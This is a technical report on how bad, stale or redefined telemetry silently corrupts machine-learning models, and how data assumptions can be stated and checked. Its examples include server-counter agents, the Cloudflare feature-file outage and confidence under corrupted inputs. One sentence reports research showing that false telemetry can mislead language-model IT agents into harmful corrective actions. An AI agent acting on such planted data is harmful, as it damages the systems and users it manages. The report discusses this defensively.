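# How bad or redefined telemetry silently corrupts deployed models, and how data assumptions are specified and checked

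## Learning from telemetry and the assumptions behind it

The *Observability Primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for instrumenting software, defines telemetry as the data a system emits about its behaviour. Hardware, software and user devices report these measurements automatically while they run. For example, a server reports how busy its processor is, and a phone app reports that a video started with the sound off. People read this data on dashboards and in logs, and machine-learning models take it as input for tasks such as ranking news feeds and setting processor speeds. Many of these models are trained on the same stream they use to make predictions.

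Learning from telemetry works only while the measurements mean what the model's developers assumed. A misconfigured driver or a colleague who redefines a field can break that assumption. The model then usually raises no error and keeps producing outputs in the normal format.

### From a counter to a feature

Each processor core contains a performance monitoring unit, which Google Cloud's documentation describes as a set of hardware counters for low-level events. One such event is the retirement of an instruction, which happens when the processor has finished the instruction and made its result permanent. The counter holds an integer with no unit or label.

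Software accesses the counter through a driver or the operating system's kernel. The Linux manual's *perf_event_open(2)* page documents one such route, in which the calling program specifies an event and sets options. Some of these options separately exclude instructions executed by the kernel, those executed by the hypervisor (the layer that runs virtual machines), and anything counted while the processor idles. Two programs that both request "instructions" can therefore get different numbers, each correct under its own settings. Hardware interrupts, among other things, can also affect the count, according to the manual.

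After the kernel, telemetry passes through a collector. *CPI2* (Zhang, Tune and colleagues, 2013) describes the whole path for a Google system that looks for programs slowing down their neighbours on shared machines. A background program on each machine counts clock cycles and retired instructions for 10 seconds in every minute, then divides cycles by instructions. The result, cycles per instruction (CPI), tends to rise when a program competes for a cache or for memory. The machine then sends a record, which is one observation containing the values of all its fields at one time. This record has five fields: the job's name, the processor type, a timestamp, the processor time used and the CPI. The timestamp is in microseconds and the usage in CPU-seconds per second, but those units appear only in comments beside the field definitions, so the software handles the two values simply as an integer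 and a floating-point number.

A collector gathers these records from several thousand machines. An aggregator then computes the mean and standard deviation of CPI for each job on each processor type, giving older days less weight. It keeps the history so that a job that runs again already has a model. At the time of the paper, the system refreshed these figures every 24 hours and sent them back to the machines. A local program on each machine flagged any task whose CPI was more than two standard deviations above the mean.

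Here CPI is a feature, meaning one input value that a model reads. Before the model reads it, the original integer has been affected by kernel options, divided, and often sent over a network. The resulting value arrives with little information attached except a field name.

### One stream, three uses

*Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical pipeline at Meta. The production model computes a prediction for each incoming record, and the pipeline logs the features and the prediction together in a table. Every few hours or days, a retraining job fits a new version of the model to the latest batch from that table, which covers one period, such as a day. The job tests the new version on a small holdout set kept out of training. If the new version does well, it replaces the old one.

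The same telemetry is therefore used for prediction, training and evaluation, so a fault in it affects all three. Shankar and colleagues imagine an app release with broken audio. Every feature related to sound is then wrong for the users who have updated. That day's predictions get worse, and the next model trains on that day's records. The holdout set probably contains the same fault, so the retrained model passes its test.

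A pipeline that retrains on daily batches leaves time between collection and training for a person or a program to inspect the whole day's data and hold the new model back. An online learner leaves no such time, because it updates its parameters as the records come in. Online learning is still useful because, as Wang, Berger and colleagues (2022) point out in *SOL*, some behaviour of a cloud workload is predictable only milliseconds or a second ahead, so a model trained in a central store would always be out of date. The volume of data is another obstacle to central training, since scanning the memory of a single 16 GB virtual machine every 300 milliseconds produces 100 MB of telemetry a minute. The drawback of online learning is that nobody can fully vet the model in advance, because it learns from the customer's workload.

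The difference is one of degree, though. At Meta, engineers often take longer to find and fix a logging bug than the pipeline takes to retrain the model. Without an automatic check, the day between retrainings therefore protects the model from bad data less than one might expect.

### SmartOverclock, an agent that learns from one counter

SOL is a framework for building safeguarded learning agents that run on individual cloud servers. An agent here is a small background program that manages one aspect of a machine. Wang and colleagues built three, and the easiest to follow is SmartOverclock, which sets processor speed.

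Overclocking means running a processor above its nominal frequency. It speeds up some work, but it uses a lot of power and can shorten the life of the hardware, so it is worthwhile only when the processor is the bottleneck. The agent cannot see inside a customer's virtual machine to check whether requests are finishing sooner, so it relies on instructions per second (IPS), averaged over the virtual machine's cores.

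The agent reads the counters every 100 milliseconds. At the end of each second, it uses the observed IPS and the current frequency to compute a state, which summarises the present situation, and a reward, which scores the last choice. It learns by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much reward each choice will bring in each state and revises the estimate after every trial. It then picks a frequency of 1.5 GHz (the nominal frequency), 1.9 GHz or 2.3 GHz for the next second. It follows what it has learned 90% of the time and picks at random the other 10%, so that it can still detect a change in the workload.

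SmartOverclock works well with good data, at least on the single server where Wang and colleagues tested it. One test workload alternated between heavy computation and idling. Running it at a fixed 2.3 GHz made it only 13% faster than SmartOverclock did and used twice the power. On a disk-bound workload, the agent kept the frequency low except during its random trials.

The agent uses IPS in its state and in its reward. A wrong reading therefore distorts both its estimate of current conditions and its evaluation of the action it just took, and the learning loop has no other measure of whether overclocking helped.

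### What has to be true of the data

A data assumption is anything that must be true of the data for the model's output to be trustworthy. These assumptions are often unwritten, or written in a form that a program can't test. *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (2025), a study of how machine-learning practitioners handle assumptions, reports that practitioners have inconsistent views of what an assumption is and record their assumptions only informally.

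The assumptions that matter for telemetry fall into five kinds. The simplest concerns type and range, for example, that a user's age is a non-negative number.

A field's unit and definition are harder to infer from its values. For example, Google's CPI records give time in microseconds since the start of 1970. If a sender switched to milliseconds, the value would still be a valid integer, but the collector would date the record to January 1970.

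Completeness means that the values are present. *Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich's guide to Google's engineering practice, describes a feature that suddenly drops from 90% of examples to 60% because somebody changed the implementation. The guide also describes a timing problem in Google's Play store, which once relied on a table that had not been updated for six months. The table's values may all have been correct when written, but refreshing them raised the install rate by 2%.

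The last kind of assumption, about distribution, is that the data a model receives in use resembles the data it learned from. Zhang and colleagues could use yesterday's CPI to judge today's because CPI changed slowly, varying by about 4% over the daily cycle of a web-search job. They kept a separate model for each processor type because the same job typically has a different CPI on each.

SmartOverclock makes assumptions of all five kinds about a single number.

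| Kind | What must hold of IPS |
|---|---|
| Type and range | It is a number between 0 and the maximum frequency times the maximum instructions per cycle |
| Unit and definition | It counts retired instructions per second, averaged over the virtual machine's cores, and the counting rule stays the same while the agent learns |
| Completeness | Readings arrive from all of those cores, and enough of them arrive in each second |
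| Timing | The readings belong to the second just past, and to the frequency that the agent has on record for that second |
| Distribution | The workload behaves in the next second much as it did in the last, and responds to frequency in a way that repeats often enough to learn |

Wang and colleagues state the range; the other rows follow mostly from how the agent uses the number. The range is wide enough to include many wrong readings. On a processor that can retire at most four instructions per cycle, the upper limit at 2.3 GHz would be 9.2 billion instructions per second.

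The paper does state one further assumption, that a workload benefits from overclocking when a higher frequency raises its IPS. Wang and colleagues call IPS an imperfect proxy that works well for most optimised workloads, and evidence from Google is consistent with this. In a batch job of 2,600 tasks, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between IPS and the transactions that the job reported. But the closely related CPI tracked response time poorly in a web-search program that spent its time waiting for other machines. A program that polls in a tight loop while it waits would mislead the agent for a different reason, because it retires many instructions without doing useful work. The IPS readings can all be accurate in such a case, so checking them alone will not expose the problem.

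### Invalid records, changes of meaning and drift

Suppose the average IPS of a virtual machine falls by a third overnight. The counters on some of its cores may have stopped and now return zero, a driver update may have excluded kernel instructions from the count, or the customer may have started a job that spends much of its time waiting for the disk. The agent receives the same lower number in all three cases.

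The stopped counters produce invalid records, which are records that break a data assumption because measurement, transport or processing went wrong. The sensible response is to discard them and repair the source. If the fault is brief, enough good data remain to learn from.

The driver update changes what a field means. The field keeps its name and format but now measures something else, or measures the same thing in another unit or by another rule. Discarding the affected records would soon leave no data, because every new record follows the new rule. Somebody has to find out what changed and either convert the new values to the old definition or retrain the model. Even correcting an error can change a field's meaning. According to the Linux manual, the generic event for branch instructions used the wrong hardware event on AMD processors before kernel version 2.6.35. A model trained on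 the old counts would have received different, more accurate counts after the upgrade.

The disk-bound job is drift, a real change that the data measure correctly. The agent needs these records most, because they show that a high frequency no longer helps. If a check discarded them as abnormal, the model would stay fitted to a workload that is no longer running.

The research literature often uses "drift" more widely than this report does. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of machine-learning monitoring, separates "natural" drift, which comes from users or markets, from "unnatural" drift, which comes from schema mismatches and pipeline errors. It also defines drift statistically. If X is the features and Y is the outcome the model predicts, feature drift is a change in P(X), the distribution of the features, and concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the distribution of the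 outcome given the features. These definitions distinguish which distribution changed, but not why. If a field switches from seconds to milliseconds, P(X) and the relation between the recorded X and Y both change, even though what the field measures has not. This report therefore uses "drift" only for the natural kind.

The distinction matters most for online learners, because they are designed to adapt. The update rule that lets SmartOverclock adjust to a customer's new job will adjust in the same way to readings from a stopped counter.

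### Silent failure

In a silent failure, a system's output becomes wrong without any error, crash or alert. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a taxonomy of faults in serving large language models, distinguishes silent failures, which return a success code and pass every standard health check, from loud ones, which cause error codes, crashes or timeouts and which engineers usually fix within hours or days. Zinkevich considers silent failures more common in machine learning than in other systems, because a model adjusts to a stale table and its performance decays only gradually.

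It is hard to say how common such failures are, because those that nobody notices aren't counted. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a preprint, classifies 19 of 36 verifiable public AI incidents as silent, meaning that no alert fired and an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint revealed the problem. The sample is small and covers many kinds of AI failure, most of which may have nothing to do with telemetry. Still, the result suggests that alerts miss a substantial share even of the incidents that become public.

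Bad telemetry may cause few visible signs of failure in an agent like SmartOverclock. Whatever its counters return, the agent picks one of three frequencies every second, and all three are valid settings. A poor choice can make a customer's work run somewhat slower than it could, or make a server draw more power than it should, but both problems also have many ordinary causes.

Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should specify their data assumptions and have the system check them explicitly. They argue that otherwise a model will often keep learning and predicting from data that violate those assumptions, until it has trained on noise and its predictions cannot be trusted.

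## How telemetry goes wrong at its source and on the way

On a platform with millions of servers, some telemetry is almost certainly wrong at any given moment, though it usually still looks like valid data when it reaches the model. Wang and colleagues give misconfigured drivers as one cause, and data whose meaning differs between processor architectures or operating systems as another. On the way to the model, networks delay records, software updates rename fields, and occasionally a query returns every column twice.

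### Counters that count something else

A processor can count hundreds of different events, but only a few at a time. According to *BayesPerf* (2021), a paper on correcting counter errors, a modern Intel core has three counters fixed to particular events and eight that software can assign, shared between the core's hardware threads. If software requests more events than the counters can track at once, the kernel rotates the events through the counters. Each event is then counted only part of the time, and software scales up the result to estimate the full count. This technique, called multiplexing, is more accurate for steady programs than for bursty ones.

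Suppose a counter is assigned to an event for 25 of every 100 milliseconds. If a program triggers the event 50 million times within those 25 milliseconds and then stops, the count scaled to the full 100 milliseconds will be 200 million, four times too high. If the burst comes while the counter is assigned to another event, the count will be zero. Both results are valid integers, and over many readings the errors look like ordinary variation in the workload.

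Intel processors have a fixed counter for retired instructions, SmartOverclock's main input, so this problem usually doesn't affect that count. But *Validation of hardware events for successful performance pattern identification* (2017) notes that none of the main makers of x86 processors, the type in most servers, promises accurate counts, or even the same count when the same program runs twice.

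A misconfigured driver causes a steadier error. If it leaves kernel instructions out of the count, for example, IPS stays within its permitted range but drops by an amount that depends on the program. A program that runs almost entirely in its own code loses almost none of its count, but one that constantly sends network packets through the kernel may lose a large share, so no single correction factor can repair the data.

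Some counters change definition with the hardware. *Exploration and Exploitation of Hidden PMU Events* (2023) explains that Intel's architectural events, such as retired instructions, behave consistently across processor generations, while non-architectural events depend on the processor's internal design and may change when Intel revises it. *BayesPerf* adds that events can vary even between processor models that share a design. A cloud fleet usually contains several generations of server, so the same field name can refer to different measurements. SmartOverclock is somewhat exposed to this problem because, besides IPS, it reads a count of stalled cycles to judge whether a workload could benefit from overclocking, and what counts as a stall depends on the processor's design.

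When documentation is vague, an assumption can be false from the first day. *CounterPoint* (Lindsay, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that compares an expert's description of a processor's inner workings with the counts the processor produces. When the tool was tested on the part of Intel's Haswell processors that translates memory addresses, the mismatches pointed to several behaviours that Intel documents poorly or not at all, including address lookups that the hardware can start and then abandon. An engineer who assumes that every counted lookup was completed could therefore be wrong on every Haswell server, even though the counts would be consistent across servers.

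### Algorithms that change inside the device

Many wearables report the output of a proprietary algorithm rather than the sensor's raw signal, and the manufacturer can replace that algorithm in any update.

In *exporting the same data from a wearable twice*, a post on the site of the smartphone-data research platform Beiwe, the Harvard biostatistician Jukka-Pekka Onnela compares two exports of one person's Apple Watch data, made in September 2020 and April 2021. He looked at heart-rate variability, which measures in milliseconds how much the time between heartbeats varies. The exports had 640 days in common, and because they covered the same heartbeats on those days, they should have matched. Their averages were close, at 52 and 55 milliseconds, but the variance was 1,240 in the first file and 572 in the second, and the correlation between the two series was only 0.67.

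Onnela presents the case as an example of algorithms that change over time. iDrop News' *Medical Researchers Warn the Apple Watch Is an Unreliable ‘Black Box’* notes that Apple released watchOS 7, a major update, between the two exports. That makes an algorithm change likely but doesn't prove it, because Onnela does not state the software versions and a separate app handled the exports. One watch is also little evidence of how common the problem is.

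Unusually, the new values replaced the old ones for days already on record. If a research team trains a model on the first export and later recomputes its features from the second, the training data will have changed even though nobody on the team edited them. The change will barely show in the averages.

Industrial signals have a similar problem. In *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)*, a process guide for machine-learning projects, Studer, Bui and colleagues (2020) warn that an update can change a signal's unit without notice, after which the model makes false predictions from the rescaled input. If a speed signal switched from kilometres per hour to metres per second, a car travelling at 90 km/h would report 25, a normal city speed in km/h. A unit change causes a sudden jump in the data on the day of the update, but sensor ageing is harder to date. As Studer and colleagues note, sensors get noisier over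 time. Their readings scatter more widely, often around roughly the right value, and some sensors eventually fail.

### Failed readings and default values

A failed reading is easy to catch at the source, where the driver can return an error code, but much harder to catch once software has replaced it with a number. Wang and colleagues' SmartMemory agent catches failed readings at the source. It looks for pages of memory that a virtual machine rarely uses, so that the server can move them to slower, cheaper memory. Hardware sets an access bit whenever a program accesses a page. The agent reads and clears these bits through a driver, then reads them again later. If the driver fails to read or clear any of them, it returns an error code and the agent rejects the sample.

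Code that ignored the error would continue with whatever bits it had. If the driver had failed to clear a bit, an idle page would look busy. If the driver had failed to read a bit and the code filled in a zero, a page that the customer's program was using would look idle, and the server might move it to slow memory.

Many programs handle a failed call by writing a default such as 0 or −1, so the data contain an unusual number of records with exactly that value. A feature at Google once became stuck at a default of −1. That value is outside the range of a count, which makes it easy to recognize as an error in count data. A default of 0 is harder to detect in SmartOverclock's data, because an idle core also retires no instructions. The agent then averages over the cores, which hides the zero. If one of four equally busy cores returns zero, the virtual machine's IPS falls by a quarter.

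A reading can also be accurate but lack information the model needs. SmartHarvest, the last of the three agents, lends a customer's idle cores to other work and predicts how many cores the customer will need 25 milliseconds ahead. When the customer uses every available core, the counter records only the number in use, even if the customer needed more. Recorded usage therefore never exceeds the number of available cores, and a model trained on it will systematically underestimate demand.

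### Late, stale and missing records

Agents on cloud servers run at lower priority than customers' work and under strict resource limits. Wang and colleagues describe a watchdog, an agent that checks for problems, that is limited to 1% of the processor and 200 MB of memory. When the server is busy, the host delays these agents for unpredictable periods, so they miss samples or act on old ones.

Delay can corrupt a rate even if every count is right. If SmartOverclock took a reading after 300 milliseconds instead of the usual 100 and still divided by 100, it would compute three times the true IPS. Dividing by the actual elapsed time would fix the arithmetic, but the interval might span two frequencies, and the agent would then attribute performance at one to the other. Readings also tend to go missing when the server is busiest, which biases the remaining data. If a collector fills gaps with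 the last known value, the series goes flat, though each stale value still looks plausible.

Missing data can be the clearest sign of a fault. Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel (2026), in *When GPUs Fail Quietly*, studied servers with GPUs, the processors that run many machine-learning jobs, at a computing centre in Göttingen, Germany. A program on each server reports the temperature, power and utilisation of every GPU, and a central system fetches these metrics at regular intervals. Sometimes a GPU "falls off the bus", meaning the server can no longer communicate with it. The program may keep reporting the other GPUs, and the server's average GPU temperature can then look normal because it no longer includes the lost one.

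The study focused on seven detachments. Five of them, on two servers, had complete telemetry, and in those five the GPU metrics gave little or no reliable warning. The number of measurements per fetch, however, dropped sharply as some or all of the GPU metrics disappeared. In June 2025, one server lost its GPU metrics many hours before the centre's health check, which runs every 30 minutes, detected the fault.

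The evidence covers only five cases on two servers. Bidollahkhani and colleagues also dated each failure by the collapse in the number of measurements, so the loss of data was bound to coincide with the failure. The archived readings were typically ten minutes apart, so a brief rise in temperature could have gone unrecorded. Still, at that resolution, almost nothing in the readings would have triggered an alarm based on values alone.

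The researchers also tested anomaly detectors with and without data about the monitoring system itself, such as how long each fetch took. With the best method, the extra data raised the average warning time from 20 to 70 minutes, but the median only from 0 to 15. Those warnings concerned gradual changes in temperature, so they aren't evidence that GPU detachments are predictable. The finding that gaps carry information is more useful for a pipeline that feeds a model. If the pipeline drops incomplete records or fills them in before anyone counts them, it destroys the main evidence that a GPU has detached.

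### Renamed and reformatted fields

Records can also change after they leave the machine. *CSTS* (Rahman, 2026) lists missing fields, renamed columns, vendor changes and mismatched parsers as causes of failure in security telemetry, where one organisation may combine logs from many suppliers. A renamed column stops the pipeline with an error if the receiving code requires the old name. If the code treats the field as optional, every later record has a gap or a default value, and the model loses a feature without any error. Reformatting can also change a value while leaving it valid, as when a parser reads the German-style number 1.250, which means 1,250, as 1.25.

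Rahman separates these faults from a problem that remains even when every field matches. The same feature can indicate opposite things in two organisations. An unusual number of connections from one machine might suggest an intruder in a small office but a healthy server in a data centre. The field measures the same thing in both places, so correcting the data would not help a model moved from one to the other.

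Outsiders can also influence telemetry. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) showed that false telemetry can mislead language-model agents that run IT operations into taking harmful corrective actions. This can happen even when the logging system works correctly, because accurate logs contain text that outsiders chose, as *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out.

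### Duplicated features: the Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for many websites. Its Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score every request, and customers use the scores to decide whether to let bots in. The model reads a feature file, which lists the features it uses. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network so that the model can respond quickly to new kinds of bot. A change to database permissions corrupted the file, as Cloudflare (2025) explains in its account of the outage.

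To build the file, a program queried a database for the names and types of the columns in a table of request features. Cloudflare's database system, ClickHouse, spreads each table over many machines. Users query a table in a database named "default", which passes the query on to underlying tables in another database, "r0". The program's query specified the table's name but not the database. This worked as long as the account running it could see only the columns listed under "default".

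At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions so that users could also see the underlying tables. They wanted queries to run under individual accounts instead of a shared one, to control access more finely. The query now also returned the columns in "r0", which filled the file with duplicate features. The new permissions and the database's output were both correct, but the change broke the query's unwritten assumption that a table's name would match only one set of columns.

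The proxy, the software that handles requests, reserved memory for at most 200 features. The model used about 60, but the bad file had more than 200. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but on these figures the number of entries must have more than tripled.

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old proxy to a new one at the time, and the two handled the same file differently. On the new proxy, the check against the limit returned an error that the code didn't handle. The program crashed, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. The old proxy showed no errors but wrongly gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots would therefore have turned away many human visitors, while those who didn't use it in their rules noticed nothing.

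The gradual rollout of the new permissions made the fault hard to diagnose. The query ran every five minutes on some part of the database cluster and produced a bad file only if engineers had already updated that part. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again, which is unusual for an internal error. The team first suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down at the same time.

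Cloudflare's account gives both 11:20 and 11:28 as the time the errors began, and an automated test detected them by 11:31. At 13:05, engineers moved two internal services to an older version of the proxy, which had the same fault but a smaller impact. They stopped producing new feature files at 14:24 and had a good one in place by 14:30. Everything was working normally at 17:06. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019 and said it would start treating its own generated configuration files as cautiously as user input.

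The crash did far more visible damage than the zeros, but it also alerted engineers within minutes. If every customer had been on the old proxy, the main symptom would have been more blocked visitors on some websites, and Cloudflare might have taken much longer to trace the problem to a list of features.

### Processors that compute wrong values

The programs that process telemetry may run on defective hardware. Software engineers typically assume that chips always work correctly, and large distributed systems often depend on any hardware error causing an immediate crash or hang. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) describes defective chips that pass the manufacturer's tests but let programs finish normally with incorrect output and no sign of an error.

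Facebook engineers began investigating such faults in 2018, and *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) reports that they had identified hundreds of processors that silently corrupt data. Error-correcting codes protect some of a processor's internal memory, but many of its calculating circuits have little comparable protection. Most server software can recover from a crash, but few programs check for a wrong sum. For this reason, *SiliFuzz* (2021), which presents a tool for testing processors, describes silent corruption as more dangerous than crashes in many settings.

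A defective server may count instructions correctly but compute the wrong IPS from the count. The record still has the correct format and a fresh timestamp, and repeating the calculation on the same chip may give the same wrong answer. Repeating it on another machine and comparing the results would expose the error, but pipelines rarely compute a feature twice. A defect in the machine that aggregates records could do more harm than one in a machine that sends them, because it affects every server that uses the aggregate.

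### Scale and correlated faults

Rare faults become routine in large fleets. A fault that affects one server in 100,000 on a given day affects about ten servers a day in a fleet of a million. The software around the counters also keeps changing. Of the 77 agents that Wang and colleagues counted on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, 25 configure a server's hardware, software or data. Their tasks range from configuring network settings every ten minutes to upgrading operating systems every few months.

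Isolated faults are fairly harmless to a model that learns from the whole fleet. If each of 10,000 servers has an independent random error of about 10% in its readings, the error in their average is about 0.1%, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of servers. But if one driver bug lowers every reading by 10%, the average also falls by 10%, and adding more servers doesn't help.

Telemetry faults often have a shared cause, because many machines have the same hardware and receive the same updates. Even processor faults can be shared. *SiliFuzz* distinguishes electrical defects, which affect one or several individual chips, from logic bugs, which are part of a processor's design and so affect every chip built to it. Google's CPI system keeps a model for each processor type, so a logic bug could make all the data for one type wrong in the same way.

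*Efficient Data Management for Intelligent Urban Mobility Systems* (Wilbur, Pugliese and colleagues, 2021) describes telemetry from 60 buses that the transit agency in Chattanooga, Tennessee, bought over about 25 years. A kit on each bus reports data such as its position and fuel level at least once a second. Every night, a program compared the number of messages on each data stream with the usual number for that day of the week, and sent an email if the count was more than two standard deviations below usual.

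The program missed a large fault. Kit failures were highly correlated within vehicle models, and the kits on ten diesel buses from the late 1990s had problems from the start. The historical averages had therefore never included normal data from those buses, and the nightly count looked the same as usual. Wilbur and colleagues then wrote a second program to list every vehicle that carried passengers that day and check that each one sent telemetry. The agency's data also feed models that predict how much energy a bus will use on a route. Without the second check, such a model could have been trained on data missing many of the fleet's oldest buses, whose fuel use may well differ most from the rest.

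## Why a model keeps predicting when its assumptions fail

A trained model is a function that takes a fixed number of values in a fixed order and combines them with numbers learned in training. Those numbers don't record what the inputs measured or in what unit. Software often raises an error when the input has the wrong shape, as Cloudflare's new proxy did when it received too many features. If the shape is right but a value is wrong, the calculation runs normally.

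### One latency in three units

Suppose a logistic regression model estimates the probability that a server is overloaded from its latency, the time it takes to answer a request. The model computes a score, 0.02 × latency − 3, and converts it into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). Its developers measured latency in milliseconds. At 100 ms the score is −1 and the probability is 27%. At 300 ms the probability is 95%. The weight is 0.02 per millisecond, but the model stores only the number 0.02, without the unit.

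An update then switches the field to microseconds. The same 100 ms latency arrives as 100,000, the score becomes 1,997, and the probability is so close to 100% that a computer rounds it to exactly 100%. Even a server that answers in 1 ms gets a probability above 99.9999%.

Somebody would probably notice if every server suddenly looked overloaded. A switch to seconds would be harder to spot. A latency of 100 ms would arrive as 0.1 and one of 300 ms as 0.3, and the model would return about 5% for both, so every server would look healthy.

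A decision tree fails differently. It applies yes-or-no tests to the features until it reaches a leaf, which holds a fixed answer, typically the share of training records in that leaf that had the outcome being predicted. Suppose one leaf covers every latency above 300 ms, and 90% of the training records there came from overloaded servers. A reading of 100,000 reaches that leaf, so the tree returns 90%, as it would for a server that really was slow. Because the tree can return only the answers stored in its leaves, even an absurd input gets an ordinary-looking answer.

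### Why confidence is a poor alarm

A classifier can be confident even when its input makes no sense. Its confidence usually means the probability it gives to its most likely class. To get these probabilities, a neural network typically computes a score for each class, raises e to the power of each score, and divides each result by their sum, so the probabilities always add up to one. If the classes are "overloaded" and "not overloaded", no probability is left over for "this reading is wrong". Confidence depends only on the gaps between the scores, which can be large even for a record that resembles neither class.

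In networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common type, the problem gets worse with distance from the training data. A ReLU returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied these networks in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input.

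When all the features of almost any input are multiplied by a growing factor, the input eventually enters a region it never leaves, because the regions are convex and finite in number. From then on each score changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the fastest-growing score and the others widens without limit, and confidence approaches 100%. The proof assumes only that no two classes have identical weights within a region.

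Hein and his co-authors tested this by scaling up images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers. Switching a field from milliseconds to microseconds multiplies its values by 1,000, though the comparison is loose because a change of unit usually scales one feature and the theorem scales all of them. The same reasoning applies to a single growing feature as long as that feature still favours one class in the last region. Many telemetry fields, unlike pixel values, have no fixed range, so telemetry is more exposed to this problem than images are.

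Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides all the scores by a constant chosen on held-out data. This cannot solve the problem, because the gaps between scores still grow without limit. Hein and colleagues also trained networks to be unsure about noise, which raised the median factor for digits to 3 × 10^15 but left it at 9.9 for a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A radial basis function network behaves better because it scores an input by its distance from the training examples, so it gives every class nearly the same probability when the input is far from all of them.

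### Confidence on corrupted inputs

Many telemetry faults leave values fairly close to the training data, where the theorem is little help and experiments are more useful. These experiments usually measure calibration. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident, for example. The expected calibration error (ECE), for which 0 is perfect, is found by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size.

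In an early large comparison, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested several ways of estimating uncertainty on images with 16 types of distortion at five intensities, and on text and advertising data. With every method, the estimates got worse as the data moved away from the training data. Temperature scaling worked well on clean images, but its calibration error rose considerably on distorted ones. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, did best overall.

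The advertising test is the closest to telemetry. The task was to predict clicks from 13 numerical and 26 categorical features, and the researchers replaced categorical values with random ones at different rates. Ensembles again did best at most rates. Temperature scaling, which tunes the predicted probabilities on clean data, gave a worse Brier score (the average squared error of those probabilities) on the corrupted data than no correction.

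Some newer models seem at first to handle corrupted data better. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent image models with three older ones. The older models became more overconfident as image corruption increased. The recent ones were underconfident on clean images, and their calibration error fell as corruption increased.

Confidence still rose relative to accuracy, which partly cancelled the models' original underconfidence. A developer who first corrects the underconfidence on clean data loses that offset. At the two highest levels of corruption, every correction method that Hekler and colleagues tried worsened the calibration of EVA, one of the recent models.

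In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on satellite images using the outputs of 16 image encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers. They then added simulated cloud, motion blur and sensor noise to the test images. At the middle level of sensor noise, average accuracy fell from 84% to 15%. Seven of the encoders had an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) above 0.6, compared with an average below 0.04 on clean images, and almost all the models were overconfident.

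The researchers also tried using low confidence to flag likely errors, by discarding the 10% of predictions in which each model was least confident. Under severe corruption, this barely improved accuracy on the remaining cases. Temperature scaling didn't help, and ensembles helped only partly. Replacing the simple classifier with a Gaussian process, which has a built-in measure of uncertainty, roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

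Lehmann and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Under corruption, the outputs of encoders trained on satellite or aerial images changed less than those of the other encoders, but lost just as much useful information. A classifier that receives nearly the same numbers as before is likely to remain about as confident. The evidence is only correlational, and one of the encoders whose output changed little was the least overconfident of all. The researchers suggest using the network's internal activations instead of its confidence to detect faults, but they have not shown that this would improve the predictions.

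Better training may reduce the problem. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports a training method with lower expected calibration error than most of the methods it was compared with, at every level of image corruption. That doesn't make its uncertainty estimates reliable enough to warn of bad inputs. Most of this evidence comes from images. For tabular medical data, which is closer to telemetry in structure, *Trust Issues* (2020) concludes that uncertainty estimates don't reliably detect inputs unlike the training data.

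Even a formal guarantee depends on the data. Conformal prediction uses a model's errors on held-out records to put an interval around each new prediction, wide enough to contain the true value at a chosen rate, such as 95%. In *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) searched for the patterns of missing training values that would lower this rate most. With about a fifth of the values missing from one column, 95% intervals contained the true value 92% of the time, and 80% intervals contained it 71% of the time. A variant designed for missing values also missed its target rate, because it assumes that whether a value is missing doesn't depend on the outcome. These are worst cases on a dataset of 442 patients, so ordinary gaps may do less harm.

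### A holdout set with the same fault

A test against known outcomes might reveal a problem even when the model's confidence doesn't. But the usual holdout test draws its records from the same batch as the training data, and Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) call it necessary but not sufficient in *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*.

Suppose the pipeline retrains the overload model on a day of latencies in microseconds. Training sets the weight to 0.00002 instead of 0.02, and the model again returns 27% for a server that takes 100 ms. The model performs well on the holdout set and keeps working as long as the field stays in microseconds. When somebody restores the field to milliseconds, the model returns about 5% for a reading of 100 and for a reading of 300. Similarly, Shankar and colleagues expect predictions to get worse a second time when the audio works again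 after the broken app release, because the current model has learned from the broken features.

Comparing the new model with the old one on the same holdout set doesn't reveal the fault. The old model returns nearly 100% for every server in that set, so the retrained model scores much better and the pipeline promotes it. A holdout set from before the fault would expose the problem, but it would also penalise a model for adapting to drift.

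The test is even weaker if the pipeline computes the outcome from the faulty field. Suppose it labels a server as overloaded when its latency a minute later is above 500. If the field is in microseconds, that threshold is half a millisecond, and practically every server exceeds it. A model that always predicts overload would then get a near-perfect score. SmartOverclock has a similar weakness because its reward depends on IPS.

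### Averages that hide a damaged slice

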